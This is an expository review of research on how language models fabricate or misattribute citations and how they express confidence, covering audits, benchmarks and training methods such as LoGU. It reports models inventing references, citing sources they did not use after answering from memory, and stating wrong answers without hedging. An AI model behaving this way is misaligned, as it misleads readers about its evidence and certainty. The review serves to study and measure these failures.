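A citation can fail in three ways. Suppose a model writes that Henrike Valdorf, the invented botanist, died in 1871.

- The model cites a biography of Valdorf that nobody wrote. A reader can discover this by searching for the title.
- The model cites a real history of a botanical garden that does not mention her death. A reader has to open the book to find out.
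- The model cites an obituary that does give 1871, but it recalled the year from training and added the obituary because it agreed. A reader who checks the obituary will find nothing wrong.

DR Tulu's citation reward penalizes the first two faults but not the third.

### References to works that do not exist

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes an invented reference in computing education research that credited a paper to several prominent scholars in the field, who did not write it and published nothing together in 2023. A hand check found 30 invented references in 14 papers. At one conference, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

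The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers before journals publish them, and from PubMed Central, which holds published journal articles. A program looked up each title in two large indexes of scholarly work. A language model then removed entries that were not academic references, and the program searched for the remaining titles again, finally on Google Scholar.

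Some titles still had no match. This also happened before language models came into wide use, because of garbled formatting and gaps in the indexes. The researchers therefore used the unmatched rate up to late 2022 as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. By August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN. The data ended that month, but if the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

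Zhao and colleagues consider this a lower bound, since they looked only for titles that do not exist. But their method estimates a total without showing which references are invented. Anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would also inflate the estimate. Papers whose wording suggests AI assistance have more unmatched references, which supports the researchers' explanation.

According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a large study in *The Lancet* found 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. That is far fewer than Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. The count depends on the method, but both studies show a steep rise. In the *Lancet* study, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

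Peer review removes few invented references. Zhao and colleagues tracked bioRxiv papers that were later published in journals and found that 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Google Scholar also lists a growing number of works that appear only in other papers' citations, so finding a title there no longer proves that the work exists.

These audits cover finished papers, so they cannot show whether the authors' AI tools could search. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models without search. The main prompts asked for at least eight papers on a topic and told the model to include only papers it was confident existed. A program compared each reference with three databases and gave it a score out of 100, based mostly on the title. Naser counted references scoring below 80 as invented, and the share of invented references ranged from 11.4%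 for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Many of these references were real papers with distorted details. With a cut-off of 65, the range falls to 9.3–23.8%. This lower cut-off seems more accurate, because a web search confirmed 71 of 75 sampled references that scored between the two cut-offs. Only 6% of the references that fell below the higher cut-off resembled no indexed work.

Naser's control condition does not support the conclusion that models invent references only when someone asks for them. No model gave references in that condition, but the prompt told them not to cite anything, so the result cannot show what they would do without that instruction. More usefully, Naser found that when a model answered the same prompt three times, references that appeared at least twice matched a real work 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those that appeared once. The answer-twice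 safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested relies on the same idea. All ten of Naser's models were small or mid-sized, so the rates do not describe the best models, even when those models work without search.

### Invented links from models that can search

Search should prevent most invented references, because a model can copy the address of a page it has just found. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested how well this works. They tried to load every page in a set of links from ten commercial models and research agents with search, most of them released in 2024 or 2025. If a page did not load, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. They classed the link as dead if they found a copy and as invented if they didn't.

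Between 5% and 18% of links did not load, and between 3% and 13% counted as invented. Of the two deep research agents, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had 13.3% of its links counted as invented, and OpenAI's Deep Research had 3.5%. The archive is incomplete, so some links counted as invented may have led to real pages that it never saved.

One remedy is urlhealth, a small program that a model can call to check its own links. It reports whether a page loads, existed once but no longer loads, probably never existed, or gives no clear result. The model can then correct its citations and check again. On 435 questions written by experts, the share of links that failed dropped from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

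These figures exclude the 10–20% of links that gave no clear result, often because a site blocks programs or charges for access. Most of those links probably work, since 89% of a sample led to a live or restricted page in a real browser. The method also needs a capable model. GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the program had already rejected, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers still failed.

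Newer systems invent fewer links. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and sent 1,000 user prompts directly to recent models from the same companies. Using Rao and colleagues' categories, they classed only 1–2% of cited links as invented. The true share may be lower, because some of those links came from the search results rather than the model's memory.

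A reference to a real work can still contain wrong details. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote bibliography entries and searched for nearly all of them. When they searched, they filled in 84.2% of the fields correctly.

Checking links also cannot show whether a page supports the claim. If a model replaces a dead link with a live page on a related subject, urlhealth will accept the new link.

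### Real sources that do not support the claim

In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight search tools could identify the source of a text. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link, making 1,600 queries in all (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review). They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results.

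The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined, and paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones. Some tools made up links or cited copies of an article on other sites. The study showed early on that access to search does not guarantee a correct citation, though the systems are now out of date and identifying an excerpt is a narrower task than supporting a claim.

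*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested whether research agents' citations supported their claims when the agents answered unsolved biomedical questions. Nearly all the citations led to real papers, except those from one model, which invented clinical trial identifiers. A judge model compared 4,649 real citations with the claims beside them and rated 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as supporting part of it, and 15.9% as pointing to the wrong paper. A second judge put the share pointing to the wrong paper at 10.6%.

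Amani and colleagues started from the claims instead of the citations. Across the systems they studied, the citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30–46% of cases. Other claims had support from a citation elsewhere in the answer, or from a page that the search returned but the answer did not cite. At least 15–20% had no support from any of these pages. The 30–46% range includes claims that may not need a source, so it is not a measure of citation recall. In ChatGPT's answers, unsupported claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

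Other results vary just as widely. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, reports a study in which about 11% of 98,020 claims lacked sufficient support. Rao and colleagues mention DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of deep research systems, on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. These studies use different questions, judges and units of counting, so they do not give a single error rate for deployed systems. But someone reading a current system's answers is much more likely to find a real source that doesn't fully support the claim than an invented link.

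Claims can lose their supporting evidence as research agents pass information along. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced this in three open deep research systems that divide the work among several agents. One agent searches and condenses pages, another writes notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The researchers sampled sentences that needed a citation and compared each with the information its agent had received. They counted an error if the input did not support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input, or the agent dropped any necessary citations. The table gives the percentage of sentences with an error.

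| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract passages from one document | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Summarise one document | – | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Summarise several documents | 62.0 | – | – |
| Write research notes | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Orchestrate the report | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Agents made few errors when they worked from one document but many when they combined sources. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of these were claims unsupported by its input, and the rest were citation mistakes, which a developer can address without improving the model's knowledge.

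Hirsch and colleagues tried two such changes. They told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and they replaced the rewritten notes with original passages. Citation recall rose by about 5 percentage points, and the reports did not get worse. The error rates in the table come from only 20 research questions, and the judge model's labels exactly matched human labels on 76% of sentences.

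### Testing whether the model used its source

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the term post-rationalisation for when a model answers from memory and then finds a document to cite. The citation can be correct but still unfaithful, because the model did not use the document to produce its answer.

They tested for it in Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model first answered a question using five documents and cited them. The researchers then copied a few cited words from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another document and asked again. The copied words do not state a fact, so a model that cites documents for their meaning should ignore them.

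Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when it was a relevant document the model had not cited before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The paper's summary describes this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, but that is the highest result from a test designed to mislead the model, so it does not give the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The experiment also did not measure how often the model would have cited the same documents without the added words.

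Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added this control in September 2026. They measured the effect of the copied words as

(share citing the document with the words added) − (share citing it without them).

The researchers first chose documents that the model had already cited for another sentence, so in the control, without the added words, it cited them somewhere in its answer in 100% of cases. With the words added, the rate was 79–90%, which taken alone would look like severe post-rationalisation. For relevant documents that the answer had not cited for the claim, the control rate was zero. The main test therefore uses this second group, and counts a citation only if it appears on the sentence that the words came from.

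In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. The training mainly rewarded correct final answers, though R-Search also earned rewards for steps in its search. The table gives the percentage of claims whose citation moved to the altered document.

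| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (other web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

By this test, about one in seven of the original model's citations was unfaithful on two of the three Wikipedia-based sets. The rate was lower on the third and much lower on other web pages. None of the agents clearly improved on the original model, and the only statistically reliable difference was R-Search's higher rate of unfaithful citations on RAGTruth. The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 percentage points, but could have missed a smaller one.

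One would expect this, since an agent loses no reward by citing the wrong passage for a right answer. But Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' own searches and gave every model the same five passages. Although this made the comparison fair, the agents might cite more faithfully when they choose their own sources.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation for the test result. The altered passage contains words from the answer, so a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite it. The test shows most clearly that a few matching words can determine which source a model cites, but it does not show that the answer came from memory.

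Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test more directly whether a model answers from memory. They take a date or number that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask the question again. The model has used the passages if it gives the false value, and has relied on memory if it gives the original. Across six open models with up to about 15 billion parameters, 1.2–15.7% of the claims the test could classify came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89–100% of the claims from memory, about as often as they did to claims from the passages.

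The rate depended on how far the researchers changed a date. For the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, it was 4.6% when they changed dates by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they changed them by 120 to 200 years. The model may therefore be rejecting implausible dates in passages that it would otherwise use.

Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic support checks could not identify which claims the model had made from memory, partly because the checking models were weak. The researchers had replaced the original value in the passages, so a good checker should have detected the mismatch between the claim and the cited passage. But in ordinary use the passage usually matches the model's memory, so even a perfect support check usually cannot show which one the model used.

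### When a reader needs faithfulness

For checking a single fact, whether a source supports the claim matters more than whether the model used that source. A reader who only wants to know whether Valdorf died in 1871 may not care how the model chose the obituary, because a reliable obituary that gives that year is good evidence either way. If the model learned the year from a different source, the obituary is additional evidence, so Abbas and colleagues go too far when they argue that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce.

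Faithfulness still matters when sources disagree. Suppose a search returns one obituary that gives a date of 1871 and two parish records that give 1872. A model that learned the 1871 date in training may cite only the obituary. A reader who checks it will find support for the claim but will not learn about the conflicting records. Checking each citation separately cannot detect this omission, so a system would also have to check the sources the model left out.

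Whether a model used the documents it cites also matters when those documents are supposed to determine the answer. A hospital might give a model its current dosing guidelines and expect the answers to change whenever the guidelines do. If the model answers from memory, its citations will look correct until the hospital changes a dose. The model may then repeat the old dose and cite the new guideline. Developers can test for this in advance by changing values in the documents, as Abbas and colleagues did.

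Wallat and colleagues add that in law and medicine, a reader may find it hard to judge whether a complex document supports an answer. The reader may trust the answer partly because the model seems to have based it on the cited document. If the model did not use the document, that trust is unjustified, even if the answer is right.

No method yet reliably identifies individual unfaithful citations. Abbas and colleagues built a detector that compares the model's word probabilities with and without the passages, but at most 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding their test to reinforcement learning and penalizing a model when its citation follows the copied words, but have not tried this.

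Some models already respond more usefully to conflicting information, by telling the reader both what the source states and that they doubt it. In about a quarter of the cases that Abbas and colleagues recorded for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it reported the altered value, gave the value it remembered, and said that the source appeared to be wrong.

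## What a statement of confidence should report

A reader can take "probably 1871" to mean either that answers like this one are usually right or that the model would usually give the same answer if asked again. These differ whenever a model keeps repeating a mistake. Calibration and discrimination are measures of how a model's confidence compares with the truth. Faithful uncertainty is the match between an answer's wording and the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right.

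### Calibration and discrimination

With good calibration, about 80% of the claims that a model marks "80% sure" are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts the claims into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct claims there:

ECE = the sum, over all bins, of (claims in the bin / all claims) × |share correct − average confidence|.

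A perfect score is 0. *MetaFaith* (2025), a study of how models put their confidence into words, also uses the Brier score, which dates from 1950 and needs no bins:

Brier score = the average, over all claims, of (confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower is again better.

AUROC, the common measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. It depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size.

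Yona and colleagues point out that a model that gives every answer a confidence of 60% and is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination. The table shows this case for ten claims, six of them correct, with two other models for comparison.

| | Constant model | Two-level model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims 1–4, correct | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Claims 5–6, correct | 60% | 40% | 95% |
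| Claim 7, wrong | 60% | 80% | 85% |
| Claims 8–10, wrong | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |

The constant model has an ECE of 0, but a reader with time to check five claims would not know which five to choose. The two-level model is equally well calibrated, and its reader would start with the five claims given 40% confidence, which include three of the four errors.

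The overconfident model has the worst calibration, but it separates correct claims from wrong ones perfectly. A developer who noticed the pattern could relabel 95% as "correct" and 85% as "wrong", and the labels would always be right. Relabelling can't help the constant model, because it gives every claim the same number. The Brier score can mislead because it combines calibration and separation in one figure. Here it ranks the constant model above the overconfident one.

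### Faithful uncertainty

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, ask whether the wording of an answer matches the model's own uncertainty, regardless of whether the answer is true. Their measure has two parts, each scored between 0 and 1.

Internal confidence depends on repetition. The researchers ask the model the same question *k* more times, 20 in their experiments, and count how many of the new answers contradict the original claim:

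confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / *k*).

Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give to the claim, judging only by how the answer words it. A judge model estimates this, and its ratings of phrases such as "highly likely" broadly agree with a survey of how people understand them. The faithfulness of an answer is then

1 − the average, over its claims, of |decisiveness − confidence|.

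The year and the day of Henrike Valdorf's death can be treated as separate claims. If one of 20 repeated answers contradicts 1871 and 12 contradict 14 March, the model's confidence is 0.95 in the year and 0.4 in the day. "Valdorf died on 14 March 1871" has a decisiveness of about 1 for both claims, so its faithfulness is 1 − (0.05 + 0.6)/2 = 0.68. "Valdorf died in 1871, possibly on 14 March" might have a decisiveness of 1 for the year and 0.4 for the day, which gives 0.98. Hedging the year as well would lower the score, since needless doubt reduces faithfulness as much as missing doubt does.

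Under the counting rule, a repeated answer of "1871" does not contradict "14 March 1871", so a model that usually gave only the year would appear confident of the day.

To compare models, Yona, Aharoni and Geva average faithfulness evenly across ten levels of confidence, so a model that asserts everything scores 0.5. Without this step, it would score well merely by being sure of most answers. A model that hedged every answer at 50% would score 0.75, because 50% is on average 25 points away from confidence values spread evenly between 0 and 100%. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) therefore overstates the measure when it describes 0.5 as the score for any wording unrelated to confidence. *MetaFaith* also reports the rank correlation between confidence and decisiveness, which a constant hedge cannot raise.

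### Doubt in ordinary answers

Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested five models from Google and OpenAI on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57, and none expressed any doubt, although their repeated answers often disagreed. An instruction to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra, which is still lower than a constant 50% would score. The hedges correlated only weakly with confidence, because the models hedged some answers they would have repeated and plainly stated some they would not have.

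Those models are now very old. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap in later models and proposes fine-tuning to close it.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models with downloadable weights, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions. They asked each question once in full and once without the name it depends on, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They did not ask the models to state their confidence. Instead, two of the researchers classified the wording the models chose.

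The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge such as "I think" or "might", ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, 64.0% of the time compared with 40.2%. But the models also hedged only 11.1% of their right answers, so in about 70% of random pairs of a wrong and a right answer, either both had a hedge or neither did, and the AUROC was only 0.56.

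Leaving out the name should have made the models much less sure. They asked for clarification a third of the time and otherwise guessed, and the error rate among their answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Yet they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions, compared with 22.3% for complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions named the person the model assumed was meant or mentioned that something was missing.

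The 75.3% figure probably overstates the problem a little, because the researchers' definition counts "likely" and "generally" as unhedged. The two raters also agreed only moderately on what a hedge was until they reread the definitions and scored the answers again. The models ran with little or no reasoning and were told to be concise, which may have made them hedge less. More importantly, the study compares hedges with whether the answers were correct, not with how sure the models were. Sadi and colleagues planned to measure consistency by repeating the questions but did not, so the study doesn't show how many of the unhedged errors were claims the models were sure of. Under the definition of faithful uncertainty, a model should not hedge those claims.

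Someone who asks a chatbot a question only once cannot see whether the answer would change. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact looked for such changes by asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Full Fact's staff scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

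Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main misinformation about the more sensitive civic questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a few cases their answers were clearly inconsistent, and one chatbot abandoned a coherent answer altogether. A change from one day to the next is an imperfect measure of a chatbot's internal confidence, since its search results or underlying model may also have changed. Whatever the cause, users need the chatbot to mark its answer as uncertain so they know it may differ the next day.

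### The case for reporting internal confidence

In their 2026 paper, Yona, Geva and Matias argue that developers should work on the match between wording and internal confidence as well as on reducing errors. Their argument mainly concerns factual questions that a model answers from memory, and it has four premises:

1. A model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones only moderately well.
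2. A model that avoids errors by abstaining must therefore withhold many right answers.
3. A model that expresses doubt can give those answers along with a warning.
4. Expressing doubt is feasible, because internal confidence, unlike truth, is a fact about the model itself.

They conclude that a model should report its internal confidence in each claim.

The claim of moderate separation relies on earlier studies, in which AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. One of these studies measured how much repeated answers differ in meaning, and this measure had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. Both are old models, and current ones may do better.

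To estimate how many correct answers a model withholds when it abstains, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, then adjusted the scores until calibration was nearly perfect, so that any loss of correct answers would come from weak discrimination. The simulated model withheld its least confident answers until its errors fell from 25% of all questions to 5%. The table shows the results per 100 questions, calculated from the shares they report.

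| | Right answers withheld | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 0% | 75 | 25 | 25% |
| AUROC 0.71 | 52% | 36 | 5 | 12% |
| AUROC 0.85 | about 28% | 54 | 5 | 8% |
| AUROC 0.95 | under 5% | over 71 | 5 | under 7% |

The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. At an AUROC of 0.71, one in eight of the answers given would still be wrong. With the same two distributions, cutting errors to 5% of the answers given would mean withholding about 97% of the correct ones. That figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions, but it suggests that the published 52% does not overstate the loss of correct answers.

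Results from a real model show a similar tradeoff. In the test by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini avoided 73% of its wrong answers by declining questions, but it also lost 27% of its right ones. This is a better tradeoff than in the simulation, but the loss of right answers is still substantial.

At an AUROC of 0.71, a model that answered every question instead of abstaining would give 39 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones per 100 questions. If it marked all 59 of these answers as doubtful, about two thirds of the answers readers were warned about would be right. Yona and colleagues compare such a model to a doctor, whom patients trust to distinguish a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis rather than to know everything.

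### Could better probes find the truth?

The downside of abstaining almost disappears at an AUROC of 0.95, so the argument weakens if researchers can extract a much better signal from the model. Some hope to do this with probes, small classifiers that detect a property such as truth in a model's internal activity. A model may represent a claim as false even while stating it.

Yona and colleagues reply that this would require one representation of truth that covers even the most obscure facts, and they doubt that it exists. Probes trained on one kind of statement often fail on others, and models make some errors with high internal confidence. They also cite an attempt to train models to confess their faults, which worked for intentional safety violations but not for hallucinations. They attribute this to a model's inability to report an error it does not internally represent.

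This evidence shows that current methods fall short, but a probe can fail because it was badly designed, so the paper rightly presents the limit as a conjecture. The case for expressing doubt holds even if the limit is temporary. As long as the best available signal stays between 0.70 and 0.85, a model that abstains to avoid errors will also withhold many correct answers. If a better signal is found, a model can use it to express doubt just as well as to decide when to abstain.

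A search tool is a more practical way to check facts than a probe, since a model that can look up Valdorf's death doesn't have to rely on memory. But Yona and colleagues argue that the model still needs a sense of its own uncertainty to decide when to search and what to do if a page contradicts what it remembers.

### Errors that carry a warning

If a model writes that Valdorf probably died on 14 March when she died on 2 June, it has still made an error, and the reader has a wrong date. Yona and colleagues define a hallucination as a confident error, so a model can reduce its hallucinations by hedging its errors, without getting anything more right. Developers who adopt this definition should therefore also report the total error rate, including hedged errors.

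Yona and colleagues argue that a wrong date with a suitable warning is a hypothesis, which the reader can check. How useful that is depends on how the answer will be used. A biographer can look for the obituary. A nurse who needs a dose immediately may be better off with no figure than with one that is right two thirds of the time, and a program that copies dates into a database may drop the word "probably". The argument also assumes that readers notice hedges and act on them, although many prefer confident answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can hedge only one date or one line of code and state the rest of the answer plainly.

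Repeated errors are harder to deal with. If a model has learned from a misprint in its training text that Valdorf died in 1817, it may give that year 20 times out of 20. Its confidence is then 1, so stating the year without a hedge is perfectly faithful, and the reader learns a false date with no warning. Yona and colleagues accept this, calling such cases "honest mistakes" and saying that only better knowledge can fix them.

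The faithfulness measure compares decisiveness, the probability that a reader would give to a claim being true, with confidence, which is how reliably the model repeats the claim. Matching the two helps the reader only if claims that the model repeats 60% of the time are right about 60% of the time. Yona and colleagues assume this calibration when they explain the benefit of hedging, but faithfulness does not guarantee it. If claims that the model repeats 90% of the time were right only 70% of the time, the faithful report would be "90% sure", although "70% sure" would be more useful to the reader.

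Developers could combine the two by ranking claims by the model's internal confidence, then using questions with known answers to estimate how often claims at each rank are correct. The resulting numbers would not be strictly faithful to the model's internal confidence, but readers could interpret them as the chance that a claim is correct. This method would still not expose the misprinted year, which would be among the claims the model is most confident about.

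Even so, if a model's hedges faithfully tracked a signal with an AUROC of 0.79, they would separate right answers from wrong ones far better than unprompted hedges do, for which Sadi and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.56.

### Which internal confidence?

The premise that reporting confidence is feasible treats internal confidence as a single quantity that researchers can measure. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They estimated the confidence of each step in three ways:

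- from the model's hidden states, the internal values it computes while writing, combined with the probabilities of its words
- from the probabilities of the likeliest next words alone
- by having the model rewrite the step ten times from the same starting point and counting how many versions agreed with the original

The estimates often disagreed. When an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved problems from a mathematics olympiad, its reasoning had an average decisiveness of 0.83. Its average confidence was 0.76 by the measure that includes hidden states, 0.91 by the one based on next words alone, and 0.73 by the one based on rewriting. The reasoning therefore sounded too sure by the first and third measures and not sure enough by the second. The disagreement is partly due to scale. The next-word measure has no natural upper limit, so the researchers divide it by 8 and cap it at 1, and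 a different divisor would change the result.

How often the model repeats an answer is the clearest measure for a reader, since it predicts what the model would answer next time. But it also depends on training. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that models have well-calibrated uncertainty after pretraining and lose some of it in post-training, which pushes them towards always giving the same answer. For example, a pretrained model might split its answers evenly between 1871 and 1872, while the assistant trained from it always says 1871. Stating that year without a hedge would accurately reflect the assistant's consistency but hide the pretrained model's uncertainty. Yona and colleagues would prefer to preserve that uncertainty, and list how to do so as an open problem.

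The two papers also differ on whether reasoning helps. Yona and colleagues cite studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models. Gani and colleagues compared matched models with and without reasoning training and found that the training alone did not improve faithfulness. They scored the wording of every reasoning step, so a model whose reasoning sounded too sure could still state its final confidence well.

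A single number also omits the reason for the doubt. A model asked "Of which tribe was this chief?" might have learned the tribe of every famous chief and still give varying answers, because the question doesn't identify the chief. "I'm 30% sure it was the Apache" would report that variation correctly, but asking which chief the user means would be much more helpful. Yona and colleagues therefore want models to distinguish doubt caused by an ambiguous question from doubt caused by missing knowledge, and to word the two differently.

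### Learning only the style of doubt

A model may learn to hedge in the right places without using its internal confidence. Yona and colleagues raise this risk, giving the example of a model that hedges whenever a question names something obscure. Models tend to be less confident about obscure subjects, so a model following this rule could score well on faithfulness in an ordinary test. The rule would fail for an obscure botanist whose dates the model reliably gets right, and for a famous one whose birthday it mixes up with someone else's.

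Test questions could include many such exceptions. Yona and colleagues also point to experiments that compare models. If a second model, given only the question, can predict the first model's confidence as well as the first model reports it, the reports may reflect only how hard the question looks. In other experiments, researchers change a model's internal state directly and check whether its report changes too, or set up games that a model can win only by judging its own confidence. Yona and colleagues describe these experiments as starting points for a proper test and do not apply them to hedging.

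## Training models to mark confidence claim by claim

A single confidence mark can cover an answer that consists of one date. But a biography may contain forty claims, and the model's confidence might be high for the person's profession, fairly high for the year of death and low for the day. If the biography ends with "I am 70% sure of this", the reader doesn't know which claims to check. The number is also ambiguous, since it could mean a 70% chance that every claim is right or that about 70% of the claims are right.

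To train a model to mark its confidence in each claim, developers need a target for each mark. They can check whether the claim is true, which trains calibration, or measure how consistently the model repeats it, which trains faithful uncertainty. Most work on long answers has used truth as the target.

### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, gave an early definition of linguistic calibration for long texts. They judge a text by the forecasts readers can make from it. For example, someone who reads a model's biography of Henrike Valdorf, the invented botanist, may later have to say when she died and assign a probability to each possible year. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if answers the reader considers 70% likely are right about 70% of the time.

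In training, the researchers take a question with a known answer, such as the year of Valdorf's death, and have a language model turn it into a request for a paragraph about her. The model being trained writes the paragraph. A simulated reader then sees the paragraph and the original question, and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the correct answer.

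Suppose there is a 70% chance that Valdorf died in 1871 and a 30% chance that she died in 1872. A paragraph that gives these odds leads the reader to the same forecast, and its expected reward is 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.61. If the paragraph states only 1871 and the reader believes it with 99% probability, the expected reward is −1.39. The logarithm is a strictly proper scoring rule, so the expected reward is highest only when the forecast matches the true odds.

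Reinforcement learning can't reward statements of confidence that the model never makes, so a fine-tuning stage comes first. Band and colleagues sampled many paragraphs for each request and had another model merge them into one summary, with confidence statements that reflect how often each claim appeared. They fine-tuned the model on these summaries. After both stages, Llama 2 7B was about as accurate as versions fine-tuned for factual accuracy and much better calibrated. This also held for scientific questions and biographies, which were not in its training.

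One weakness is that the reward for each paragraph depends on a single question. If that question is about the year of death, nothing checks the paragraph's claims about Valdorf's education. Later methods check every claim or sentence.

### Replacing false claims with admissions of doubt

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, wanted models to fix two faults: stating things plainly when they should express doubt, and expressing doubt about things they know. They built training data from the model's own answers, with GPT-4o as an assistant:

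1. The model writes an ordinary long answer. GPT-4o splits it into atomic claims and checks each one against Wikipedia or search results.
2. GPT-4o writes a good version. It keeps the true claims and turns some of the false ones into admissions of doubt, such as "I am not sure when Valdorf was born". A cap limits the share of such admissions, and the remaining false claims disappear.
3. GPT-4o also writes a bad version, which doubts some of the true claims and states the false ones plainly.
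4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the good versions, which teaches it to express doubt at all.
5. They then use DPO to make it prefer the good version to the original answer, and the original to the bad version. The first preference works against too little doubt and the second against misplaced doubt.

The table shows the average number of claims per biography written by Mistral 7B, a small open model. Accuracy is the share of plainly stated claims that are correct.

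| | Correct | Incorrect | Marked as doubtful | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.7 | 27.9 | – | 38.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 13.6 | 11.4 | 3.8 | 54.5% |
| After DPO | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 65.4% |

Llama 3 8B improved from 51.9% to 71.4%. However, Mistral removed its errors mostly by leaving claims out. It made 21 fewer false claims per biography but expressed only six doubts, and it also lost about five correct claims. Mistral learned this from the good versions, which omit any false claims above the cap.

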